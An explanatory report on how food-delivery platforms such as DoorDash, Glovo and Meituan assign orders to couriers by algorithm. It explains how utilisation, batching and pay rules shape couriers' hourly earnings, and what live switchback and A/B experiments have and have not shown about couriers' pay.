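# How algorithmic order dispatch affects delivery couriers' pay, workload and efficiency

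## How does an algorithm assign deliveries, and what does a courier's hourly pay depend on?

Food-delivery platforms take orders for restaurant meals through an app, charge fees, and pay couriers, usually as independent contractors, to deliver the food. DoorDash, Uber Eats and Grubhub work this way in the United States, and Meituan runs the largest such service in China. The platform's software also handles dispatch, which means choosing which courier gets each order, when, and with which other orders.

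Dispatch matters to couriers because many of them are paid per delivery or per minute spent delivering, and earn nothing between deliveries. Dispatch rules affect how much of a courier's time is spent delivering, but it is harder to work out whether they also change hourly pay.

### From the customer's tap to the drop-off

When a customer places an order, the restaurant starts cooking and the order joins a pool of others that still lack a courier. *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) describes how DoorDash's software first lists the couriers who could plausibly take the order, either because they are waiting nearby or because they are about to finish another delivery. The software also looks for other orders that could share the trip because they come from the same restaurant or block, or go to nearby addresses.

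For each candidate pairing, the software then uses separate models to predict when the food will be ready and how likely the courier is to accept. Other models estimate how long the courier will spend travelling, parking, collecting the order at the counter and walking back to the vehicle. Some of these predictions are simple averages, such as the typical parking time at a given store over the past month.

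The algorithm uses these predictions to score each pairing, weighing the courier time it would take against the speed of the delivery. Long or complicated routes score lower because each uncertain estimate along the way adds to the error. A solver then picks the set of pairings with the best total score. It may hold an order back if a better-placed courier will soon be free, or if a courier sent now would have to wait at the counter. Otherwise, the platform sends an offer to one courier's phone, and if that courier declines, it has to find another.

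This process repeats about every 20 seconds, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026). In the paper's two-week experiment, the average order under DoorDash's standard settings took 32.6 minutes from placement to delivery. The courier spent 19.4 minutes on it, from acceptance to drop-off, including 4.6 minutes waiting at the restaurant. A courier therefore accepted the order about 13 minutes after it was placed, on average, and much of that was presumably cooking time.

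The predictions are the machine-learning part: statistical models that engineers fit to past deliveries. The matching is classical optimisation, of a kind that mathematicians studied long before delivery apps. Jin (2020), in *Next-Generation Optimization for Dasher Dispatch at DoorDash*, recounts how the company changed methods here. Its older system gave each courier one order at a time, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for pairing two lists at the best total score, did the matching. That was slow on large problems and had no way to represent a trip with two deliveries. DoorDash replaced it with a mixed-integer program, which in simplified form reads:

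maximise the sum of score(route, courier) × x(route, courier)

Here x is 1 if the courier gets the route and 0 if not. Each courier gets at most one route, which may include several orders, and each order appears in at most one chosen route. A commercial solver solved the matching problem up to ten times faster than the old method. When DoorDash ran both side by side, they produced the same solution more than 99% of the time, and the remaining cases were ties between equally good solutions. *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* reports that Meituan also combines prediction with optimisation and finds a solution in seconds.

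### Speed against batching

The score has to trade off two things, as a small example shows. Two orders, A and B, will both be ready at the same restaurant in five minutes, and two free couriers are each five minutes away. Both customers live ten minutes from the restaurant and four minutes from each other. The example leaves out time spent on parking and handovers.

If each courier takes one order, both meals arrive after 15 minutes, and the two deliveries use 30 minutes of courier time. If one courier takes both (batching), meal A still arrives after 15 minutes and meal B arrives after 19. The deliveries then use 19 minutes of courier time, and the second courier stays free for other work. Batching therefore saves 11 minutes of courier time but makes customer B wait 4 minutes longer. On these numbers, the platform should batch unless it values a minute of a customer's time at more than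 2.75 minutes of a courier's.

If the second courier is instead ten minutes from the restaurant, B arrives after 20 minutes when delivered separately and still after 19 on the shared trip, so batching is better on both counts. This is why platforms batch more orders when couriers are scarce. In most supply conditions, however, a higher batch rate may save on courier costs but can slow deliveries, as Feng, Liao and Xie (2026) write in *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization*. How much delay to accept for a given saving is a business decision, though DoorDash has begun to let a learned model adjust this balance for each store.

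### The meal delivery routing problem

*The Meal Delivery Routing Problem* (Reyes, Erera and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Grubhub, defines the problem mathematically and supplies test data. The inputs are the restaurants' locations, the orders and the couriers' shifts. Each order lists a restaurant, the time it was placed, the time the food will be ready and a drop-off address. Each shift has a starting place, a start time and an end time. The software has the restaurants and shifts in advance but receives each order only when the customer places it. The task is to find routes that do well on several measures, including orders delivered, time from order to delivery, courier pay per order and courier utilisation.

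Their algorithm solves the problem afresh every five minutes. It begins by dividing the number of orders that will soon be ready by the number of couriers who will soon be free, and rounds up. Thirty orders and twelve couriers give a target of three orders per bundle; with more couriers than orders the target is one. It groups orders from the same restaurant accordingly, and then scores each pairing of a bundle with a courier:

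score = orders in the bundle ÷ time until the courier finishes the last drop-off − θ × delay in picking up the food

The first term is the number of deliveries the courier makes per unit of time. In the two-courier case above, a single order gives one delivery in 15 minutes, or 4 an hour, and the shared trip gives two in 19 minutes, or 6.3 an hour. The second term is a penalty for letting food go cold, and θ sets its size. The formula does not include the courier's earnings.

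The algorithm may also send a courier to a restaurant before settling exactly which orders she will carry, so that an order placed later can still be added to the bundle.

In Reyes and colleagues' simulations of 240 days, built from real order histories, forbidding bundles raised the share of undelivered orders from 0.25% to 0.69% and the time food waited before pickup from 1.9 to 2.5 minutes. The average time from click to door hardly changed. So in these simulations bundling mostly kept orders from going undelivered at busy times and made little difference to the typical customer.

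Re-running the software every two minutes instead of every five made service slightly worse, apparently because it assigned couriers before enough orders had gathered to make good bundles. *Data Driven Optimization for Meal Delivery* (2025) likewise reports that strategically holding back some orders cut costs by 12% in a simulation on Meituan data. DoorDash's software runs every 20 seconds, but it can still delay offering an order to a courier while re-evaluating it each cycle.

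The 2018 model assumes that couriers accept every instruction and stay where they are between jobs, although real couriers turn down work and move around. The paper acknowledges this major omission.

### How a courier's hour divides

Here is an invented but fairly ordinary hour for a courier who stays connected to one app from six to seven.

| Time | What the courier does | Category |
|---|---|---|
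| 18:00–18:06 | Waits for an offer | Idle time |
| 18:06–18:12 | Accepts one order, rides to the restaurant | Trip time |
| 18:12–18:17 | Stands at the counter | Trip time (pickup wait) |
| 18:17–18:26 | Delivers the order | Trip time |
| 18:26–18:32 | Rides back towards the restaurants | Idle time |
| 18:32–18:38 | Accepts two orders from one restaurant, rides there | Trip time |
| 18:38–18:42 | Stands at the counter | Trip time (pickup wait) |
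| 18:42–18:57 | Delivers both, the first at 18:51 | Trip time |
| 18:57–19:00 | Waits for an offer | Idle time |

In this example, logged-in time is 60 minutes. Trip time runs from accepting an order to the last drop-off or cancellation and totals 45 minutes, including nine minutes when the courier is standing still, waiting at pickup. The remaining 15 minutes are idle time. Utilisation is trip time divided by logged-in time, which is 75% here.

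The *Notice of Adoption* (2025) from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces a minimum pay rate for delivery workers, uses essentially these definitions but calls idle time "on-call time". DoorDash likewise divides active time by online time. Reyes and colleagues count only driving and the handling of pickups and drop-offs as utilised time, and exclude waiting. By their measure, utilisation in the hour above is 70%, because they exclude the nine minutes at the counter and count the six-minute ride back towards the restaurants as driving. Comparing utilisation figures from different sources therefore requires checking how each source defines utilisation.

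"Idle" is also a slightly unfair word for the six minutes from 18:26, which are work in any ordinary sense. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025), a study of delivery drivers in Washington State, explains that drop-offs are often in residential streets and offers come near restaurants, so couriers have reason to travel back between jobs, and they do so at their own expense.

### The earnings identity

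A courier's hourly earnings break into three factors:

**earnings per logged-in hour = utilisation × deliveries per trip hour × earnings per delivery**

A courier's hourly pay is, by definition, earnings divided by logged-in hours. This equals (trip hours ÷ logged-in hours) × (deliveries ÷ trip hours) × (earnings ÷ deliveries), because trip hours and deliveries cancel. Earnings include tips and are counted before subtracting the courier's own costs, such as fuel and repairs.

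The courier in the table made three deliveries in 45 minutes of trip time, a rate of four per trip hour. If each delivery brought in $8 on average, the courier earned 0.75 × 4 × $8 = $24 for the hour.

The same calculation works for New York City as a whole. In an average week from April to June 2025, couriers there logged 1,286,750 hours, of which 1,026,401 were trip time. They made 3,270,585 deliveries and earned $30.9 million in pay and tips. That gives a utilisation of 79.8%, 3.19 deliveries per trip hour and $9.45 per delivery. Multiplying the three gives $24.03 an hour. Hourly earnings have since reached $27.32, according to DCWP's *Delivery App Report* (2026).

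These averages pool all couriers, so they don't show how much earnings vary between individuals. They also come from reports that each app files separately. If a courier waits an hour with two apps open, the reports count two idle hours, which makes her utilisation look lower than it is. In the data that An and colleagues used, about a quarter of drivers worked on more than one delivery app in a given month, and about 15% on a given day.

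Dividing an hour by the average delivery time understates deliveries per trip hour when orders are batched, because the minutes of a shared trip are counted once for each order. DoorDash's deliveries averaged 19.4 minutes from acceptance to drop-off, which gives about 3.1 per trip hour, but 47.5% of them were batched, so the actual rate should be higher. In the table, the three orders took 20, 19 and 25 minutes. Their average gives 2.8 deliveries per trip hour, while the true figure is four.

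A gain in one factor of the identity can be offset by a fall in another. Suppose better predictions remove all nine minutes of pickup wait from the hour above. Trip time falls to 36 minutes and deliveries per trip hour rise from four to five. But utilisation drops from 75% to 60%, so the courier still makes three deliveries and earns $24. The nine minutes saved become idle time, and her pay rises only if another order arrives to fill them.

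An individual courier may well get an extra delivery, but the average across all couriers depends on how many orders are delivered and how many hours couriers are logged in. If 100 couriers log in for an hour and customers place 300 orders, the average is three deliveries each, however the software assigns them, as long as all are delivered. Dispatch can raise that average by completing orders that would otherwise have failed, by making delivery quick or cheap enough that customers order more, or by getting the work done with fewer logged-in hours. The reduction in hours is hard to sustain where anyone can sign up and log on, because better hourly pay draws in more couriers. Dispatch may also change earnings per delivery if the pay for an order depends on how the courier carries it.

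High utilisation is no proof of good pay either. When Reyes and colleagues forbade bundling, their simulated couriers were busier and delivered fewer orders.

### Offers, assignments and ways of paying

DoorDash's couriers may accept or decline any offer, so Feng and colleagues call the engineers' term "assigning" a misnomer. On most American apps, An and colleagues write, an offer shows the pickup and drop-off locations, the estimated time and distance, and the total pay, which generally includes any tip the customer has already promised. A courier can refuse an offer or let it time out, but will typically get fewer and less attractive offers later. *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* (2025) describes a data set of 654,343 offers that Meituan made to 4,955 of its couriers over eight days in 2022, including whether the courier accepted each one.

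How much a courier gains from being able to decline an offer depends on how long she then waits for another. Suppose she usually makes $24 an hour, or 40 cents a minute, and is offered $6 for a 25-minute trip, which pays 24 cents a minute. If she declines and then gets a $9 offer for a 20-minute trip, she comes out ahead only if that offer arrives within about twelve minutes. She should therefore decline on a busy evening, but on a slow afternoon the $6 trip may be the best offer available. Refusals also lengthen measured idle time, so the idle minutes in platform data reflect both couriers' choices and a lack of orders.

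Whether couriers are paid for waiting at a restaurant depends on how the app calculates pay. DoorDash offers two modes. In Earn per Offer, base pay ranges from $2 to $10 or more per offer, depending on estimated time, distance and desirability (DoorDash, *Your Door to Reliable Paydays*). Couriers see the guaranteed minimum before accepting, and an unexpected ten-minute wait at the restaurant generally earns them nothing extra. In Earn by Time, DoorDash pays couriers for the time from acceptance to drop-off, including the wait at the restaurant (DoorDash, 2024). In exchange, couriers give up much of their right to refuse orders. They may decline one offer an hour, and a second refusal ends their session in that mode.

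An hourly rate of this kind covers trip time only. At a rate of $16, the courier in the table would get $12 in base pay for her 45 minutes on trips and no base pay for the other 15 minutes. Under the Grubhub model, by contrast, couriers got $10 per order or $15 per hour on duty, whichever was higher, so a courier with a single order in an hour still got $15.

New York's rule lets a platform choose between two ways to calculate pay. Under the first, its total payments to couriers must cover the minimum rate for all their logged-in time, including idle hours. Under the second, it pays only for trip time, at the minimum rate divided by 0.6. Both methods give the same pay per logged-in hour when utilisation, the share of logged-in time spent on trips, is exactly 60%. The second gives a third more at 80% utilisation and about 12% less at 53%, the lowest level at which a platform may ordinarily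 use that method.

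## What have live experiments on dispatch found?

Delivery companies test new dispatch rules on real orders before adopting them. These live experiments should be the best evidence on how dispatch affects couriers, because companies choose at random where to apply the new rule. But the published effects are small, and almost none of the results include couriers' earnings.

### Why a simple A/B test misleads

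In an ordinary A/B test of a dispatch rule, a company randomly assigns each order to the new rule or the old one and compares the two groups. This works as long as the rule used for one order doesn't affect the others. In dispatch it does, because all the orders draw on the same couriers. Statisticians call this problem interference.

Suppose orders come in pairs, and each pair has two free couriers, one five minutes from the restaurant and the other 15 minutes away. The old rule assigns the two couriers at random, so the average ride to the restaurant is ten minutes. The new rule gives more weight to speed, so when a new-rule order is paired with an old-rule order, the new-rule order always gets the nearer courier.

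If a coin toss assigns each order to the new or old rule, half of the new-rule orders compete with an old-rule order and get the nearer courier. The other half compete with another new-rule order, and each has an equal chance of getting the nearer courier. New-rule orders therefore average 7.5 minutes and old-rule orders 12.5, an apparent gain of five minutes. If the company then applies the new rule to everyone, no order has priority over another and the average returns to ten minutes. The true effect is zero, because the measured gain came entirely from new-rule orders taking nearer couriers from the comparison group.

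Comparing couriers' output can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example of 100 couriers and 300 orders, suppose a new rule puts half of the couriers at the front of the queue. They might make 3.5 deliveries each while the others make 2.5, so a test comparing the two groups would show a 40% gain. Once the rule covers all 100 couriers, none has priority over the rest, and the average returns to three because there are still only 300 orders.

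Interference between test groups can also hide a real benefit. *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash* (Kastelman and Ramesh, 2018) gives the example of a surcharge used when couriers were scarce. If only half of customers see the higher fee, demand falls by less than in a full launch. Customers who don't see the fee also get some of the faster service, because both groups share the same couriers.

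### Switching whole regions

A switchback experiment avoids most of this problem by putting every order in a region under the same rule for a block of time. When the block ends, the software randomly chooses a rule for that region again. Analysts then compare averages across blocks and regions instead of individual orders. In the paired example, the new-rule and old-rule blocks both average ten minutes, so the test correctly shows no difference. The method predates the internet. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) describes how dairy researchers alternated diets for the same cow and measured her milk.

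Switchback experiments produce a much smaller sample. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, describe one city that switches hourly for two weeks, which yields 336 observations however many orders customers place. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) puts the usual gain from a new ride-hailing dispatch rule at only 0.5% to 2%, which is hard to detect in a few hundred noisy observations.

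Smaller regions and shorter time blocks give more observations, but they put more deliveries near a border, where couriers pass from one rule to the other. Feng and Bauman (2022), in *Balancing Network Effects, Learning Effects, and Power in Experiments*, warn that some interference remains at these borders. Short blocks also create another bias. Kastelman and Ramesh give the example of a rule that is slow to assign long-distance orders. Deliveries in its blocks look quick because the long-distance orders are still waiting when the other rule takes over.

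Each block also starts with the couriers wherever the previous block left them. This is carryover, and Hu and Wager explain it by comparing two rules. One sends the nearest free courier. The other looks ahead and keeps couriers near places that will soon be busy. Some invented numbers show how much damage carryover can do:

- Used permanently, the nearest-courier rule delivers in 32 minutes on average and the forward-looking rule in 30.
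- In the test, the rules alternate every two hours, and couriers take an hour to settle into the positions that each rule produces.
- During that hour, the nearest-courier rule benefits from the good positions it inherits and averages 30.5 minutes. The forward-looking rule starts from bad positions and averages 31.5.

The averages over full blocks are 31.25 and 30.75 minutes, so the test measures a half-minute gain when the true gain is two minutes.

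One remedy is to discard data from the start of each block, known as the burn-in period. In this example, dropping the first hour gives the right answer but discards half the data. Hu and Wager prove that without burn-in, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than in inverse proportion to the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes at least eight times as long. With burn-in, it takes only a little more than four times as long. Their proof assumes that the effects of past decisions fade exponentially, so it does not cover effects that build up or persist.

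How long carryover lasts depends on the change. Bojinov and colleagues write that the effect of surge pricing, a temporary price rise at busy times, typically fades within one or two hours. But in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024), Xiong, Chin and Taylor found that, in a large set of past experiments on a ride-hailing platform, 68% of the estimated effects changed sign depending on how long the treatment had been running. For instance, a new surge-pricing rule may put customers off at once and then attract more drivers, which shortens waits and wins customers back, so an experiment with short blocks would measure only the initial loss. The best design they found for that platform used random block lengths, on average twice as long as the existing ones, and cut the mean squared error by 33%.

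### Changes that take weeks

Longer blocks don't help measure changes that take weeks. Feng and Bauman point out that a switchback can't measure how couriers learn to respond to a new rule, or whether they stay with the company, because each courier keeps moving between the two rules. Similarly, if a rule raises hourly pay and more people log on as a result, the newcomers work in both kinds of block, so the comparison misses the extra competition for orders.

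Their post compares three designs that DoorDash uses. Power here means the ability to detect a small effect.

| What the company randomises | Interference | Slow changes in courier behaviour | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and time blocks (switchback) | Small | Missed | Moderate |
| Individual couriers | Severe | Captured | High |
| Whole markets | Little or none | Captured | Low |

Randomising whole markets is the most suitable design for measuring average hourly pay, because the number of couriers can then settle separately in each market. DoorDash has too few markets for this to work well in most cases. It usually runs a switchback to measure delivery quality and a separate courier-level test to measure retention. These tests are a sensible way to decide whether to launch a feature, but neither would show how the average pay of all couriers changes over several months.

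### DoorDash's adjustable speed weight

The test by Wu and colleagues is the most informative recent test of food dispatch about couriers' time. Their system leaves DoorDash's matching software in place and adjusts one number in it, the weight on fast delivery. Every 20 seconds, the system sets each store's weight to 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times its standard value. A lower weight favours batching nearby orders with one courier, and a higher weight favours sending them with separate couriers.

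In the earlier example of two orders from one restaurant, batching was the better choice unless a customer's minute counted for more than 2.75 courier minutes. If the standard weight were 2.5, the software would batch the orders. A multiplier of 1.2 would raise the weight to 3, so the software would send two couriers.

The choice for each store depends on three measurements, which make up its "state":

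- the number of deliveries outstanding;
- the median time that couriers are waiting there for food;
- a measure of how scarce couriers are.

The scarcity measure is a regional figure adjusted for each store. If a store has twice as many suitable couriers within reach as the regional median, its scarcity figure is half the regional one.

A learning system also needs a score for its past choices, which engineers call the reward. Here it is:

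reward = −(average of α × time from order to drop-off + β × excess courier time)

Excess courier time is the time from acceptance to drop-off, minus the direct travel time from restaurant to customer. The first delivery in the sample hour took 20 minutes from acceptance, including a nine-minute ride to the customer, so its excess was 11 minutes. The constants α and β set the balance between speed and efficiency, and the formula does not include courier pay. Wu and colleagues chose α = 0.9 because it kept the system from always favouring either speed or batching.

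The reward arrives late because the average delivery ends 19 minutes after the courier accepts it, and by then the software has run almost 60 more times. The reward is also averaged over the whole region, because a store that takes a courier may leave a neighbouring store short of couriers. Averaging makes the reward a fairer measure of the overall result, but also makes it harder to tell which store's choice was responsible.

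DoorDash gathered the training data in two rounds of about two days each, using a random 0.5% of regions at a time. The multipliers were random in the first round, and a first version of the model chose half of them in the second. DoorDash used the resulting data, about 3.5 million records, to train a very small neural network to estimate the future reward of each multiplier in each state. Rewards are discounted by 1% per cycle, so one that arrives 23 minutes later counts about half as much as an immediate one. Effects that take days, such as couriers quitting, therefore have practically no influence on what the network learns.

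Learning from a fixed set of records, known as offline training, has a well-known danger. If the records contain few cases of the 0.8 multiplier at a crowded store, the network may overestimate its value by accident, and the system will then choose it for exactly that reason. The engineers therefore added a conservative penalty:

penalty = log(sum of exp Q for all five multipliers) − Q for the multiplier in the record

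Q is the estimated future reward. The penalty grows when the network gives untried multipliers a higher Q than the one DoorDash used, so training lowers those unsupported estimates. As a further precaution, one copy of the network selects the best next multiplier and another estimates its value.

### What the DoorDash test found

The live test covered about 4,000 regions for two weeks. Every two hours, a random draw assigned about half of them to the learned system and left the rest on the standard weight. This gave roughly 670,000 combinations of region and time block, enough to detect effects of about a second.

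| Measure | Standard weight | Adjusted effect | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deliveries in a batch | 47.52% | +0.495 points | +1.0% |
| Courier active time per delivery | 1,163 seconds | −1.26 seconds | −0.11% |
| Pickup wait per delivery | 277 seconds | −0.86 seconds | −0.31% |
| Time from order to drop-off | 1,956 seconds | +0.97 seconds (not significant) | +0.05% |
| Deliveries 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.012 points (not significant) | −0.6% |

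These estimates use a statistical adjustment that reduces chance differences between the groups. Without it, the estimated fall in active time is larger, at 3.2 seconds. Results at dinner were similar. Batching rose by 0.6 points, active time fell by 1.29 seconds, and slightly fewer deliveries were 20 minutes late.

The system increased batching and saved some courier time, as its designers intended, without a detectable delay for customers. Over a shift of 25 deliveries, an individual courier's active time falls by only about 32 seconds, about 21 of them at the counter.

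However, these figures probably understate the saving, because Wu and colleagues count the minutes of a shared trip once for each order. In the sample hour, the 25-minute trip with two orders would count as 44 minutes of active time, 19 for one order and 25 for the other. Two separate 20-minute trips would count as only 40 minutes, although they would take the courier 15 minutes longer. Batching can therefore raise the recorded average active time per delivery even when it saves the courier a good deal of time.

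By a rough calculation, the measure might miss about 1.6 seconds of saved courier time per delivery. For every 1,000 deliveries, about five more went in a batch, which means two or three extra shared trips. If each of those trips saved 11 minutes, as in the earlier example, the total would be around 27 minutes. Even if the full saving were 0.3% of courier time, and couriers filled all of it with paid deliveries at the usual rate, someone on $24 an hour would gain only about seven cents an hour.

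The paper doesn't show whether couriers gained even that much, because it doesn't report deliveries per logged-in hour, idle time, earnings or how the work was spread among couriers. The saved seconds may have become idle time. Couriers may also have earned less per delivery on the extra batches, depending on how DoorDash priced them. The paper's impact statement recommends that companies using such systems monitor courier waiting and workload.

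DoorDash has since described a broader system that sets the batch rate together with peak pay, the bonus it offers couriers at busy times. In a post on the system, Feng and colleagues write that it minimises delivery time within a fixed budget for bonuses and "Dasher cost". To learn how couriers respond to bonuses, the company ran a small courier-level experiment that raised peak pay by $1 for some and lowered it by $1 for others, so that the cuts would offset the increases. Feng and colleagues report that the full system improved delivery quality and reduced total cost in several A/B tests, but they give no figures. If Dasher cost means payments to couriers, the lower total cost may mean that couriers received less per delivery. Their hourly pay could still have risen if they made more deliveries per hour.

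### Glovo's matching weights

Glovo, a delivery company based in Barcelona, has published a test of a similar trade-off. Masip and Palau (2024), in *Tuning Glovo's Dispatching Engine at Scale via Optimal Treatment Rules*, give a simplified version of the cost that the company's software assigns to each pairing of a courier and an order:

cost = a × courier's distance + b × courier's time + c × customer's delivery time

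The software scores each pairing of courier and order by a weighted sum of distance, travel time and arrival time, and looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total. In the paper's example, a courier finishing another delivery would travel a distance of 7 in 7 minutes for the new order, which would arrive after 12 minutes. An idle courier would travel a distance of 8 in 8 minutes, but the order would arrive after 11. With all three weights at 1, the busy courier scores 26 and the idle one 27, so the busy courier gets the order. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, the busy courier scores 31 and the idle one 30, so the idle courier gets it. Changing the weights can therefore change who gets the work, even when the two options differ by only a minute.

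Glovo first searches for good weights in a simulator, which replays past days in a city using the real orders and couriers' real login and logout times. The search produces a set of options in which customers can't get faster deliveries unless couriers spend more time on each order. For each city, Glovo then picks the option that minimises customers' delivery time while keeping the region's average courier time within a limit. Because the simulated couriers' hours are fixed, this stage can't show whether new weights would change the hours that real couriers work.

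Because the simulator is imperfect, the company also tests the new weights live. Each day, it randomly assigns each city either the old weights or the new ones. Using day-long blocks should greatly reduce carryover, since most couriers start afresh the next morning, but it provides few observations.

From a live test, Masip and Palau estimated that using the new weights everywhere would improve customer delivery time, their target measure, by 0.6%. They also trained a model to pick the cities where the new weights would help, and estimated a 1.4% improvement from using them only there.

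The advantage of picking which cities use the new weights looks fragile. The estimate averages gains of 0.74%, 0.93%, 5.17%, 0.21% and 0.34% from five subsets of the data. Without the 5.17%, the average is about 0.6%, the same as for using the new weights everywhere. Another method of choosing cities did almost perfectly on artificial data but would have made the real result 0.8% worse. According to the paper, the experiments may be too small for this kind of analysis. The paper reports no live results for couriers, even though courier time is one of the two things the weights are meant to balance.

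### Few tests report pay

Pay data is scarce even though platforms run many experiments. A DoorDash engineering post mentions more than 25 experiments a week, and the company expects 95% of them to fail at first. Published tests are a small and probably favourable selection, since engineers have more reason to write about a system that worked.

Platforms mostly publish results about customers. *UME* (2026) describes a 20-day test of arrival-time predictions on Keeta, Meituan's international delivery app. In a newly launched city, prediction errors fell by 15% and severe delays by 19%, and customer complaints about inaccurate arrival times fell by 59% during the test. The published results don't cover couriers' waiting, output or pay. Neither DoorDash nor Glovo reports hourly earnings from the tests described above, so their results don't show how dispatch affects food couriers' pay.

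A recent ride-hailing test does report income. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new matching model for the Chinese company DiDi in three cities outside China. The existing system predicts whether each driver will accept a trip and whether the driver or passenger will cancel, turns these predictions into a score, and then matches drivers to passengers. The new model combines these steps, choosing one driver-passenger pair at a time and reconsidering the remaining options after each choice. The two systems alternated in one-hour blocks for 14 days.

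Driver income rose by 2.99% and completed trips by 3.84%. Drivers accepted more of the requests they received, and both drivers and passengers cancelled less often. Because income rose less than trips did, drivers earned about 0.8% less per trip. The paper doesn't specify whether income means the total for all drivers, the average per driver or the average per hour. The experiment's one-hour blocks are also too short to show whether better earnings would attract more drivers and reduce each driver's gain.

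Still, the result shows that dispatch can raise average income by saving trips that would otherwise not have taken place. Food delivery seems to offer less room for this. *A Framework for Multi-stage Bonus Allocation in meal delivery Platform* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that customers or the platform cancelled about 165,000 of Meituan's 30 million daily orders because no courier had accepted them. The paper's better-targeted bonuses cut cancellations by more than a quarter, but even preventing all of those cancellations would give couriers only about 0.55% more deliveries.

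## How much of the rise in courier output at Meituan came from dispatch?

Dispatch appears to account for much less than the whole rise in courier output at Meituan, although no published figure isolates its effect. The number of orders that a full-time courier delivered in a day more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, according to Meituan. The company credits a new dispatch system, but its order volume also doubled in those years, and individual parts of the system produced gains of only about 1% in its own experiments.

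### From human dispatchers to a citywide solver

The main source is *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, a 2024 paper by Yile Liang and 22 co-authors, all but three of them from Meituan. It describes four generations of dispatch. At first, experienced dispatchers assigned orders by hand. Software then took over, assigning each area's orders one at a time to the best courier at that moment. As order volume grew, service deteriorated badly and the calculations took too long.

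Assigning orders one at a time can make couriers travel longer than necessary. Suppose courier A is three minutes from restaurant 1 and four from restaurant 2, while courier B is five minutes from restaurant 1 and twelve from restaurant 2. If the software assigns restaurant 1's order first, it sends A, who is closer, and then has to send B to restaurant 2, for a total of 15 minutes. If it assigns both orders together, it sends B to restaurant 1 and A to restaurant 2, for a total of nine minutes.

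The next version of Meituan's dispatch system considered an area's orders together. It used simple rules to find an answer within ten seconds, but its matches got worse as order volume rose. The current version covers a whole city and runs every 30 seconds.

Meituan dates this system to 2019, but Synced's *Meituan Drives Instant Food Delivery With AI Super Brain* (January 2019) describes earlier software that already tracked couriers' movements, predicted arrival times and used the predictions in dispatch. The company's comparison of 2019 with 2022 therefore doesn't measure the gain from replacing human dispatchers.

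Couriers usually accept the orders the software offers them. In the data set of Meituan offers described earlier, couriers accepted 89.1% of offers, and 30.7% of couriers never declined one in eight days, according to *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery*.

### Learning routes from couriers

In each cycle, the software predicts the route a courier would take if she got a new order, and uses that route to score her for the order.

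To find a route, the software sorts the courier's orders by promised delivery time and inserts each pickup and drop-off where it fits best. It then tries moving late stops forward and early stops back. Liang and colleagues report that this method finds the best possible route within ten milliseconds in 97% of cases. In the hour before noon, the software makes more than 48 million of these route calculations a minute.

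Meituan originally defined the best route by distance and lateness, but couriers often rode differently. If the software predicts the wrong route, it also gets the arrival times wrong. The company therefore used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people are aiming for from what they do. The software gives each route a cost, which is a weighted sum of its distance, time, complexity and fit with the courier's habits. It then assumes:

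probability of a route = exp(−cost) ÷ sum of exp(−cost) for all candidate routes

If two candidate routes have costs of 1 and 2, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. If couriers usually take the second route, training adjusts the weights until that route becomes more likely than the first. The paper does not report a separate live result for this change.

### Uncertain cooking times and shifting priorities

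A courier with several orders can fall behind on all of them if one restaurant is slow. Meituan's software therefore samples many possible cooking times and works out how late the courier would be in each case. In simplified form, the score is:

expected penalty = (1 − α) × average lateness + α × average lateness in the worst cases

Suppose courier A would always be two minutes late. Courier B would be on time eight times out of ten and eight minutes late the other two, an average of 1.6 minutes late. If α is 0, B gets the order. If α is 0.5 and the worst cases are the worst fifth, B's penalty rises to 4.8 while A's stays at 2, so A gets it. The software resets α every 30 minutes based on recent results, and tends to set it higher at lunchtime and in bad weather.

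The software also changes how much it cares about each goal, such as courier efficiency or punctuality. It compares current performance with a target based on past results for the same city and time of day, and updates the weight on each goal:

new weight = γ × shortfall + (1 − γ) × old weight

If γ is 0.2, the old weight is 1 and the shortfall is 3, the new weight is 1.4. If performance meets the target instead, the shortfall counts as zero and the weight falls to 0.8. Managers can raise the target for a goal they consider more important. The paper gives lateness and added distance as examples of scores and describes no target for couriers' hourly earnings.

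### Learning which orders go together

At the noon peak, a Meituan courier may carry up to five orders. A hundred orders can form 4,950 pairs but more than 75 million groups of five, so the software can't check every group.

One shortcut is to assign orders in several rounds, with at most one new order per courier in each. A machine-learning model decides which orders go first. Meituan trained it to imitate the solutions of a slower, more thorough algorithm. In an offline test on past orders from across China, the method improved the assignment score by 5% to 10%, but the score does not measure courier output.

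Another shortcut comes from experienced couriers. Meituan's engineers interviewed and observed couriers and found that many combined orders more flexibly than the obvious rule of grouping those with nearby pickups, nearby drop-offs and similar deadlines. For example, a courier might take a meal from a shopping centre to an office tower, collect another meal beside the tower and deliver it to the flats behind.

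To copy this skill, the engineers built a network from experienced couriers' past trips. Each point is a pair of areas, one for pickup and one for drop-off, and a link joins two pairs that couriers served one after the other. A graph neural network learns from these links and turns each point into a list of numbers. Pairs that work well together get similar lists, and the software considers giving their orders to the same courier. If this works as intended, newcomers get sets of orders that previously only an experienced courier would have known to combine.

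### What Meituan's experiments found

Liang and colleagues report three live tests.

| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring that allows for uncertain cooking times | Nine cities, at least two weeks each | Travel distance −1.20%, on-time rate +0.27 points |
| Adaptive weights | Five cities, at least two weeks each | Travel distance −0.92%, on-time rate +0.33 points |
| Reassigning orders to another courier | Ten cities, two weeks | Reassigned orders delivered more than one minute faster |

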